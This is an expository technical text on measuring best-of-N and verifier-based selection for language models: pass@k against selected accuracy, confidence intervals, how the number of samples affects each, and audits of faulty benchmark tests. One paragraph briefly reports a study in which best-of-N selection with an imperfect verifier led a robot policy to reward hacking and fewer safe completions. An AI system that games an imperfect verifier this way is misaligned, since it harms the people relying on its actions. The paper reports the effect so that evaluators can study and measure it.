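All the scores should come from samples drawn at one temperature, even though Codex's best pass@1 came at a lower temperature than its best pass@100. Otherwise, the differences between scores reflect the change in temperature as well as the effect of repeated sampling. Chen and colleagues drew all the samples for their Codex-S comparison at temperature 0.8, so the model's pass@1, selected accuracy and pass@100 can be compared directly. If the practical alternative is a single answer at low temperature, its accuracy should be a separate baseline.

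The right temperature depends on what the system is for. The temperature with the highest pass@k may not give the highest selected accuracy, because more varied samples can include more convincing wrong answers. If the goal is to return the best answer, it makes sense to tune temperature for selected accuracy, using problems outside the test set. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, a study of image generators, used selected accuracy to tune a different setting, which controls how strongly the prompt guides the image. Best-of-16 accuracy on separate prompts was higher at 7 than at the usual 4.5, although the final results were almost the same. Li and colleagues also found that solve rates changed little across a wide range of temperatures, so a long search may not be worthwhile.

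If a system always takes four candidates from each of two models, a random subset of eight from a larger pool will often contain five or six from one model. Drawing four at random from each model's candidates separately keeps the subset consistent with the system.

### Keeping selection apart from grading

If a selector picks a program that passes a set of tests and the grader then runs the same tests, selected accuracy automatically equals pass@k, however weak the tests are. Galanti and colleagues avoid this by selecting with a benchmark's public tests and grading with the rest. BigCodeBench, one of their four benchmarks, doesn't separate public tests from the rest, so they split each problem's tests into a visible set for selection and a held-out set for grading.

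The same problem arises when a model is the judge. Shah and Li show that judging the winner by the same scores that picked it overstates its quality, because a candidate wins partly by happening to get a score that is too high. The top score can keep rising with more candidates even when they are all equally good. For this reason, Bhatnagar uses different models to pick images and to judge them.

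A verifier's training data must also exclude the test problems. A verifier trained on labeled solutions to a test problem may have learned the answer, and would then select better in the evaluation than in use. Splitting one problem's candidates between the training and test sets also leaks the answer, so the data must be split by problem.

This also applies to smaller adjustments. Yue and Qu's weighted vote has two constants that control how much the verifier's scores count, and they set both constants on a separate calibration set. Li and colleagues split their data by date, so that everything used for training appeared online before the validation problems, which appeared before the test problems.

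### Systems that may submit several answers

Some systems can return more than one answer. Programming contests, for instance, allow several submissions, with a penalty for wrong ones. Li and colleagues' measure for AlphaCode, a system that writes contest programs, is 10@k: the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples and submits at most ten. It first discards programs that fail the example tests in the problem statement, which removes about 99% of them. It then groups the rest by their outputs on generated inputs and submits one program from each group, starting with the largest. The results for its largest model were:

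| Samples per problem | Validation, without grouping | Validation, with grouping | Test, with grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% | 29.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% | not reported |

There are only 117 validation problems, so the 2.4-point gain from grouping at a million samples amounts to about three problems.

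Pass@k is still the ceiling, since it is the score with all k samples submitted, and the selection gap becomes pass@k minus 10@k. The random baseline changes from pass@1 to pass@10, the probability that ten random submissions solve a problem. Comparing 10@k with pass@1 would credit the selector with the benefit of nine extra tries.

Whether a ranking beats chance can depend on the number of submissions. In the ten-candidate example, suppose the system submits the top two of its five candidates. At least one is correct in 110 of the 252 subsets, or 0.437, compared with 0.378 for two random submissions. The ranking was worse than chance with one submission but is better with two, because the correct candidate at rank 3 is often among the top two of the five.

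### How uncertain is the gap?

Chen and colleagues' Codex-S result has a selection gap of 33 points on 164 problems. Each problem contributes either 0 or 1 to the gap, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{164}} = 0.037$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about ±7 points, so it runs from 26 to 40. The gap is clearly real, but a second system with a gap of 28 points on a similar set might be no better. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many problems.

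Treating pass@k and selected accuracy as coming from separate sets of problems gives an interval of ±10 points, which is too wide because the two scores tend to rise and fall together. Treating the 16,400 candidates as independent gives ±0.7 points, which is far too narrow because a hundred attempts at one problem give little information about how the system does on other problems.

The paired bootstrap gets this right for any of the measures, including ratios such as headroom recovered. It works as follows:

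1. Draw 164 problems at random from the 164, with replacement. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each problem brings its whole pool, with all labels and scores.
2. Compute pass@k, selected accuracy and the gap on this set.
3. Repeat 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 gaps as the interval.

"Paired" means that each redraw uses the same problems for both scores. The interval already includes the random variation from sampling candidates, because that variation affects each problem's result. If the data contain several pools for the same problem, Shah and Li advise averaging their results first and redrawing the problem as a unit.

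Yue and Qu report a gap of 30.9 points on 441 problems, with a bootstrap interval of 27.7 to 34.3. That is ±3.3 points, narrower than the ±4.3 the simple formula gives for a gap of that size. They averaged each problem's result over nine combinations of generator and verifier, so most problems no longer count as exactly 0 or 1 and the results vary less between problems. Using n larger than k has a similar effect.

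When two verifiers run on the same pools, pass@k is the same for both, so the difference between their gaps equals the difference in selected-answer accuracy. Only problems where one verifier succeeds and the other fails affect this difference. Suppose verifier A succeeds where B fails on 20 of 164 problems, and B succeeds where A fails on 10. A is ahead by 6.1 points, with an interval of about ±6.5 points, so the evidence that A is better is weak.

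On small benchmarks, confidence intervals based on the normal distribution can be unreliable. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) cites Bowyer and colleagues, who found this and recommended Bayesian methods or others suited to small samples. Bootstrapping doesn't fully solve this either, because it can only resample the problems already in the benchmark.

### Reruns and training seeds

The bootstrap treats the trained models as fixed. Li and colleagues distinguish two further sources of variation: sampling again from the same model gives different candidates, and training again with a different random seed gives a different model. Averaging over many subsets reduces the variation from sampling. To account for the variation from training, they trained at least three models per setting, but only for their most important comparison because of the cost. Yue and Qu trained three generators and three verifiers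 and tested all nine combinations. Repeated training is needed to show that one way of training verifiers is better than another, but not to support a claim about one particular verifier.

Galanti and colleagues found that separate runs of one seven-billion-parameter model differed in single-sample accuracy by about 1.5 to 2.3 points. A two-point difference between scores from different runs may therefore be due to chance alone, which is another reason to compare selectors on frozen pools of samples.

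A judge model can also give the same candidate a different score on each call. The evaluation should save these scores with the candidates and base each selection on as many calls per candidate as the real system will use. If the system will call the judge once but the evaluation averages three scores, the evaluation measures a different selector. Three saved scores per candidate can still be used to evaluate a one-call system by computing selected accuracy separately from each set of scores and then averaging the three results.

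Trying many selectors on the same test problems and reporting the best one exaggerates its accuracy, just as the top-scoring candidate tends to look better than it is. Bhatnagar guarded against this by writing down one main test, including the selector and the number of samples, before generating any test images. Choosing the selector on separate problems and running only that one on the test set also guards against it.

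## Choosing the number of samples

With the same generator and verifier, a system can fail mostly at generation when it draws 10 samples and mostly at selection when it draws 100. Drawing more samples never lowers pass@k, but selected accuracy usually levels off and sometimes falls. The coverage shortfall therefore shrinks while the selection gap grows, so which is larger depends on k.

### Large Language Monkeys

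In 2024, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of 128 randomly chosen problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems. They tested three selectors: majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. For each k, they ran each selector on 100 random subsets of k samples and averaged the results.

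Pass@k rose from 82.9% at k = 100 to 98.44% (126 of the 128 problems) at k = 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selector that improved the most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. So about 20 more problems had a correct candidate, but the selector chose a correct answer for only about one more problem.

The table adds two smaller values of k, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* calculated from the same samples. All three selectors improved at first and leveled off at around 100 samples, so selected accuracy at k = 10 should lie between the values for 1 and 100.

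| k | Pass@k | Selected accuracy | Coverage shortfall | Selection gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 73 points | 0 |
| 10 | 61% | 27% to 41% | 39 points | 20 to 34 points |
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% | 17.1 points | 42.4 points |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% | 1.6 points | 57.0 points |

The shortfall is the larger part of the error with 10 samples, but the gap is larger with 100. Increasing the number of samples also reverses the comparison between pass@k and conditional selection accuracy (A), which we use to judge whether full coverage or a perfect verifier would add more. With one sample, A is 100% because there is nothing to select, and pass@1 is 27%. With 100 samples, A is 49%, below the pass@k of 83%.

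### Why pass@k rises slowly

Pass@k for a single problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, where p is the chance that one sample solves it. For a set of n problems, it is the average:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Putting the average success rate into the pass@k formula for a single problem overestimates pass@k whenever the problems differ in difficulty, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves. For example, two problems with success rates of 90% and 10% have pass@2 values of 99% and 19%, which average 59%, but the formula gives 75% for their average rate of 50%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, an average rate of 27% would give a pass@10 of 96%, but the true figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

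The hard problems are also why pass@k takes so many samples to approach its limit. A problem with p = 0.5 needs 7 samples for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. A problem with p = 0.01 needs 459, and one with p = 0.001 needs 4,603. Bay and Yearick show that if the success rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1), the gap between pass@k and 100% eventually shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$, where a smaller α means more problems with success rates near zero. With α = 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many samples. If the model has no chance of solving some problems, pass@k levels off below 100%.

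As k grows, pass@k depends more and more on the hardest problems. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation Through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* that a small change in a problem's p changes its pass@k by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. At k = 100, that factor is 37 for a problem with p = 0.01 and practically zero for a problem with p = 0.5.

Which of two generators scores higher can depend on k. Ge and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its own outputs. In one case, training raised pass@1 on the 2024 AIME by 7.8 points but lowered pass@1024 by 16.7 points. The same reversal occurred in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and math benchmark, but in none of the 16 for programming and factual questions.

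### Why selected accuracy levels off

A verifier that only accepts or rejects shows why more samples stop helping. Suppose it accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns a random accepted candidate. A share pt of all candidates is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The accuracy among accepted candidates is therefore

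$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, but the probability that an accepted candidate is correct doesn't depend on k.

Here are the results for t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 with two generators, one that solves each problem with probability 0.5 and one with probability 0.05. If the verifier rejects every candidate, the system returns one at random.

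| k | Pass@k, p = 0.5 | Selected, p = 0.5 | Pass@k, p = 0.05 | Selected, p = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 87.5% | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 40.1% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 99.4% | 32.1% |

At k = 100, both generators have a pass@k above 99%, but with the same verifier the selection gap is 10 points for the stronger generator and 67 for the weaker one. Someone who saw only one of these gaps would probably call the verifier good or bad depending on which one they saw.

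When the verifier accepts a candidate, the odds that the candidate is correct are multiplied by t/f, which is 9 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, while the weaker generator's odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, or 32%. To reach 90% with the weaker generator, the verifier would have to cut its rate of accepting wrong answers from 10% to about 0.5%.

For the weaker generator, the main cause of error also changes with k. At k = 10 the shortfall is 60 points and the gap is 15, but the gap first exceeds the shortfall at k = 21.

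Real problems vary in difficulty, so each has its own plateau, and the benchmark's plateau is their average. Hou's verifier with 10% of its verdicts flipped had t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. The generator's pass@1 was 20.9%, and if every problem had that success rate, the plateau would be 70%. Hou measured 53.1% with 32 samples, as expected if many of the problems were much harder than the average.

Majority vote has a different plateau. As k grows, the most common answer in the pool becomes the one the model is most likely to give, so the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems for which that answer is correct. Bay and Yearick analyzed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each of 500 MATH problems. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but majority-vote accuracy leveled off at 45% by about 64 samples.

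The correct answer can win the vote without a strict majority. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On more than half of the problems that the vote got right, the correct answer won with less than half of the votes because the wrong answers were scattered.

### When more samples make the answer worse

If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, voting over more samples lowers accuracy on that problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the number of samples grows, pass@k approaches 100%, while the vote's accuracy falls from 30% toward zero. Whether a larger vote raises or lowers accuracy on a whole benchmark depends on how many such problems it contains.

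Best-of-N accuracy can also fall when the number of samples gets too large. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter verifier on grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of solutions per problem to 400, then started to fall. They suggested that with enough solutions, the risk of finding a wrong one that the verifier rates highly outweighs the benefit of further search. They used 100 solutions per problem in most of their tests because that captured most of the gain with a modest amount of computation.

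Newer experiments have found declines in selected-answer accuracy at much smaller k. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) drew 80 answers from each of 20 model configurations to 120 recent competition questions. The median pass@k rose from 56.5% to 82.1%. The model with the best single-sample accuracy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reached a pass@80 of 91.7%. But choosing its answer with the highest average log-probability per token lowered accuracy from 75.6% with one sample to 65.8% with 80. The same rule had helped Codex-S, so a selection rule that helps one model can harm another.

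*SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested judges that choose among an AI agent's attempts at a task. Majority voting and a plain agent acting as judge did best with five attempts and worse with ten, although a refined judge kept improving overall. The test used only 14 tasks, so the exact number of attempts that works best is uncertain.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results for an imperfect verifier that chose among a robot's candidate actions. In one group of safety tasks, the robot finished safely 82% of the time with 30 candidates but only 70% with 75. This group was chosen to show the effect, so it isn't typical. With a perfect verifier, more candidates raised safe completion over all 60 cases from 43.8% to 49.8%, so the extra candidates themselves didn't cause the drop.

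### Do results at small k predict results at large k?

Most verifiers output a score, so t and f depend on the threshold for acceptance. A strict threshold accepts few wrong candidates but also rejects many correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. The area under the curve is the chance that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half.

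Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that for a single problem, the accuracy of best-of-k depends only on p and this curve:

$$\text{accuracy at }k = 1-k(1-p)\int_0^1 \psi(f)^{k-1}\,df$$

$$\psi(f) = (1-p)(1-f)+p\,(1-t(f))$$

The formula comes from the chance that a wrong candidate is selected. If a wrong candidate's score equals the threshold with false-positive rate f, another random candidate scores lower with probability ψ(f), so the wrong candidate outscores all k − 1 others with probability $\psi(f)^{k-1}$. Averaging this over f and multiplying by the expected number of wrong candidates, k(1 − p), gives that chance. For a perfect verifier, t(f) is always 1 and the formula reduces to pass@k.

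Going from one sample to two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2 × area − 1), where "area" is the area under the whole curve. At large k, accuracy depends only on the highest scores. If the curve starts at the origin, accuracy approaches the value given by the plateau formula above, with t/f replaced by the curve's slope at the origin. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%.

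Two verifiers can therefore perform the same at small k and very differently at large k. Suppose p is 0.05 and verifier A is the earlier accept-or-reject verifier. Verifier B scores 80% of correct candidates above every wrong one but can't tell the other 20% from wrong ones. Both ROC curves have an area of 0.90.

| k | Best-of-k with A | Best-of-k with B | Pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
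| 2 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 17.3% | 19.3% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 25.2% | 34.2% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 32.1% | 98.3% | 99.4% |

Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any finite number of samples, there are other verifiers whose accuracy is almost identical up to that number but then falls to zero or rises to 100%. If we know that the ROC curve is concave (has no dents), we can rule out a decline, but we still can't tell how high accuracy will go.

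The result on concave curves also applies to the decline that Cobbe and colleagues found. If best-of-N accuracy on a problem falls as k grows, the verifier's curve for that problem cannot be concave, which means that over some range of scores, higher-scoring candidates are less likely to be correct than lower-scoring ones.

Dorner and colleagues checked the formula with Qwen3 and Llama models on a few grade-school math questions, using 1,000 scored answers per question. The predictions were very accurate, but the researchers estimated the ROC curves from the same answers they used to simulate best-of-N, so this tests the formula more than the ability to forecast. On one question, verifiers had nearly identical accuracy up to three samples but diverged after that. Over the full set of questions, a 4-billion-parameter verifier did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one at small k but fell behind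 at larger k.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where a decline might set in. They assume that the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow two different bell curves. If correct candidates score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls. The highest score among the wrong candidates catches up with the highest among the correct ones at roughly

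$$k^\star = e^{d^2/2}$$

where d is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, $k^\star$ is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is about 7. With such sensitivity to the spread, the formula is better as a warning than as a way to set k exactly. Yano and colleagues estimate the two curves from the scores alone, by assuming that the group with the higher mean is the correct one, so the method needs no answer key. That assumption could easily fail on problems where the verifier prefers wrong answers.

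An answer key for some problems makes forecasting more feasible than the impossibility result suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimates the success rates and the verifier's error rates from a small labeled sample, then calculates selected accuracy at larger k. With 32 samples per problem and a simulated accept-or-reject verifier, its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 points for extending the observed curve with a power law. For selection by highest score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the method was off by 3.3 points and the power law by only 1.6. This fits the theory, since a small sample contains few of the highest scores.

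The best threshold also changes with k. In the same paper's tests on SWE-bench Verified, requiring a verifier score of at least 0.5 lowered the success rate with one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt. In these tests, the method used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more.

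### False positives and weaker generators

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that imperfect tests prevent many cheap models from matching an expensive one by sampling until an answer passes. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming tasks, to select answers, and much larger sets of tests to grade them. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also converted each number to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

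If a system keeps sampling until a program passes the tests, its accuracy can't exceed that of the passing programs. Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit was lower for weaker models, whose passing programs were more often wrong. For several models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so no number of samples would have let them match it. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests.

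The plateau formula predicts this pattern, since a lower p gives a lower plateau when t and f stay the same. But f varies between generators. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that on HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, because the share of wrong programs that pass is different from the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. Then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though each one is more likely to pass.

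Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and counted zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. It was much higher for some models when the penalty was low, and zero when the penalty was high enough.

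More attempts become risky because easy tasks usually get a passing program first, which leaves mostly hard tasks. To model Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues treated 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. After two attempts, 97% of the tasks still without a passing program are hard, and a program that passes the tests for a hard task is correct 37% of the time. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts.

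This decline differs from the one Cobbe and colleagues reported. Allowing more attempts never lowers the accuracy of a system that stops at the first passing program, but it increases the number of wrong programs the system returns when it could have returned nothing. If users can cope with "no answer" much better than with a wrong one, it makes sense to plot wrong answers against k along with selected accuracy.

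### Which k to use

The diagnosis should set k to the number of samples the system can draw in practice. If it will draw 8, the relevant numbers are pass@8 and selected-answer accuracy at 8. A large gap between them at 1,000 samples isn't a reason to replace the verifier if the system will never draw that many.

It also helps to plot both curves at k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the affordable limit, using the same saved pools. Their shapes suggest what to do next:

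- If selected accuracy is still rising at the limit, a larger budget would probably help.
- If it is flat while pass@k keeps rising, more samples will only widen the gap. A better verifier or selection rule could use the samples that are already there.
- If it is falling, the system should draw fewer samples until the selector improves.
- If both curves are flat and close together, the generator needs to change.

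The last few points of a curve are often within each other's error bars, so it is safer to choose both k and the selector on problems separate from those used for the final evaluation.

Pass@k at very large k, such as 10,000, is useful only for testing whether the generator can reach a correct answer at all. If the score is zero, no verifier could have helped. Brown and colleagues found this with the Pythia models, a family of small open models, which solved none of the problems in a set of programming contests in 10,000 attempts. A high score is much weaker evidence, because some of the successes may be lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, for example, rose from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. A larger k also gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a grader that wrongly accepts one answer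 in 2,000 could inflate pass@100 by up to 4.9 points. By the same formula, a problem that the model can't solve would have a 99% chance of counting as solved after 10,000 attempts.

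## Checking that the counted successes are real

A problem counts toward pass@k if the grader accepts any of its k candidates, so a single lucky guess or grading mistake is enough. Both barely change selected accuracy, because it depends on only one candidate per problem. They therefore widen the selection gap between the two scores, which makes the verifier look worse than it is.

### Lucky guesses

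Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and answers four-option questions at random. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.75^{16} = 0.99$$

Pass@16 is therefore 99%. Majority vote returns the right option about 25% of the time, and so does a verifier that is no better than the generator at answering the question. The selection gap is 74 points, but this doesn't show a severe verifier failure, because the candidates contain nothing to check. A verifier could pick the right option only by answering the question itself, which would make the generator unnecessary.

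Most models answer some questions reliably and guess on the rest. If a model always answers 100 of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly and guesses at random on the others, its pass@16 is 99.5% and an uninformed selector scores 62.5%, so the 37-point gap comes entirely from guessing.

With m equally likely answers, random guessing has a pass@k of $1-(1-1/m)^k$. This is the guessing baseline:

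| Possible answers | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 34% | 81% | 100% |
| 30 | 13% | 42% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9.5% |

Numerical answers can be easy to guess too. *Beyond Pass@k* describes a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a pass@k of 100% on these problems with 8,192 samples, but blind guessing would also reach 100% with that many samples.

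The formula probably understates the problem, because models guess plausible values instead of random ones. An easy check is to grade each question's candidates against the answer to a different question from the same benchmark. Any successes are coincidences, so they show how far variety alone can raise pass@k. Removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions works better but takes more labor. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) turned 166 multiple-choice questions from Portuguese exams into open ones, and two native speakers checked that each question still had a single answer.

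### Wrong answers that pass

A grader that passes only 1% of wrong answers sounds good enough. But if the model never solves a problem, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates passes anyway is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$$

On an invented benchmark of 200 problems, the model almost always produces a correct candidate within 100 samples for 120 problems and never does for the other 80. The selector returns a correct candidate for 90 problems. The grader's errors are unrelated to the verifier's preferences.

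| Quantity | True value | With the faulty grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@100 | 60.0% | 85.4% |
| Selected accuracy | 45.0% | 45.6% |
| Coverage shortfall | 40.0 points | 14.6 points |
| Selection gap | 15.0 points | 39.8 points |

The generator causes most of the errors, but the measured scores put most of the blame on the verifier.

The 63% figure depends on the grader's errors being spread evenly across problems. Suppose one unsolved problem in twenty has tests that pass 20% of wrong programs, and the tests for the others pass none. The average error rate is still 1%, but only 5% of the unsolved problems are wrongly counted as solved. Estimating how much these errors inflate pass@k therefore requires error rates for individual problems, not just the average.

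If the verifier shares the grader's weaknesses, as when both run the same tests, both scores rise together and the gap stays small.

### Correct answers that fail

A wrong answer key usually makes a benchmark error look like a generator failure. When Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each of 128 grade-school math problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to match the answer key on only one problem, and that problem's key was wrong. The weaker Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the problem counted as solved for it but not for the 70B model.

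Tests can also be flaky, so that the same program passes on one run and fails on another. Brown and colleagues found flaky tests for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. Even the benchmark's own reference solutions occasionally failed some of these tests. In two cases, the program had to handle Python sets, which have no fixed order, and candidates that didn't sort them passed only when the order happened to match. Removing all the problems with flaky tests made little difference to the overall results.

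The same researchers ran the tests from CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one correct solution failed. Some problems allow several outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as zero where the problem specifies a positive number.

Whether such errors lower pass@k depends on how they are distributed. If the tests fail every correct program for a problem, more samples don't help, and the problem adds to the coverage shortfall. If the tests fail correct programs at random, more samples make up for the errors in pass@k, but not in selected-answer accuracy, which scores only one program per problem. Suppose a generator is right half the time and the tests fail 20% of its correct programs at random. With 16 candidates, pass@16 is still almost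 100%, but a selector that always returned a correct program would score only 80%. The 20-point gap would look like a selection problem even though every selected program was correct.

| Fault | Effect on pass@k | Effect on selected accuracy | Part that gets the blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessable answers | High without any knowledge | Near the guessing rate on unknown answers | Verifier |
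| Grader passes scattered wrong candidates | Too high, especially at large k | Slightly too high | Verifier |
| Verifier and grader use the same weak tests | Too high | Too high | Neither |
| Wrong answer key, or tests that fail every correct program | Too low | Too low | Generator |
| Tests that fail correct programs at random | Slightly too low | Too low | Verifier |

Rerunning the tests several times on each passing candidate and on the reference solution takes some computing time but catches most flaky tests. An expert is needed to find tests that consistently check for the wrong behavior.

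### Audits of current programming benchmarks

This problem persists in SWE-bench Verified, which was meant to solve it. OpenAI had annotators review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 judged free of major problems. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), OpenAI later reviewed 138 of the 500 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently, and found tests that reject correct submissions in at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) adds that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, since OpenAI chose the 138 because o3 had trouble with them. But those 138 tasks make up most of a strong model's coverage shortfall.

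Some wrong programs also pass the tests. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for the same benchmark and ran them on patches (proposed code changes) from the 30 top-ranked systems. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed before, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the system that had held it dropped to fifth place. The estimate was lower in a study summarized in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), where researchers judged 7.8% of passing patches from three systems to be incorrect.

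Stricter tests can also reject correct solutions. Before publishing their results, Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests requiring behavior specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. Most of the effort in making better tests may therefore go into checking them.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 tasks, has similar problems. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes a project that collected 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. For *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a language model rated each task's tests and the outcomes were reviewed manually. Only 461 of the 731 tasks met the standard.

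*RoboBugBench* (2026) argues that a benchmark should measure wrong passes and wrong failures together and publish both or neither. This also matters when comparing pass@k with selected-answer accuracy, because rechecking only the failed problems can only raise pass@k, and rechecking only the successes can only lower it. Any correction to the grader should apply to every saved candidate so that both scores reflect it, which requires no new samples.

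### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Math graders usually check only the final answer, so a candidate can count as correct even if its reasoning is wrong. That may be acceptable for a user who needs only the number, but a verifier that checks the reasoning has no basis for choosing that candidate.

Brown and colleagues checked this by hand for their grade-school problems. They read 105 chains of reasoning in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the answer in the key, three for each of 35 problems.

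| Single-sample accuracy on the problem | Chains read | Sound | Unsound | Wrong answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 to 25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25 to 75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75 to 100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 96 of the 105 chains (91%) were sound. Most were sound even on problems the model rarely solved, although that evidence comes from only five problems.

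Yue and Qu got a very different result in geometry. They audited 195 problems for which their generator, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on geometry, had produced the right number at least once. From each problem's candidates with the right answer, they took the one their verifier scored highest and asked GPT-5.4 to find the first step that didn't follow from the given facts. They didn't give GPT-5.4 the answer key, the verifier's score or any other candidate. It labeled 12 derivations as supported, 181 as refuted and two as uncertain. The most common errors were inventing relations, such as assuming that lines were parallel, and applying theorems without establishing their conditions.

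Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, including the 12 "supported" ones, and a second model agreed with 33 of 34. Yue and Qu caution that these checks don't establish the critic's accuracy over the whole set. They also chose the candidates specially for the audit, so the 6% support rate doesn't estimate how often a right answer has a valid derivation. About 12% of the refutations involved facts that the text didn't fully determine, such as the order of points on an arc. Overturning that share of the 181 refutations would raise the number of supported derivations to about 34, or 17%.

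The difference between 91% and 6% probably has several causes. A grade-school problem takes a few arithmetic steps, and a mistake in one usually changes the answer. In geometry, a model can assume that an angle is a right angle, because it usually is in such problems, and get the correct answer without proving the assumption. The geometry problems were also hard. A specialized solver had failed on 92% of the full set. The critic's standard may also have been stricter, since it could refute a derivation over one unsupported step. And Yue and Qu had trained the generator on solutions chosen for their correct answers, which may have taught it faulty derivations that happen to reach the right answer.

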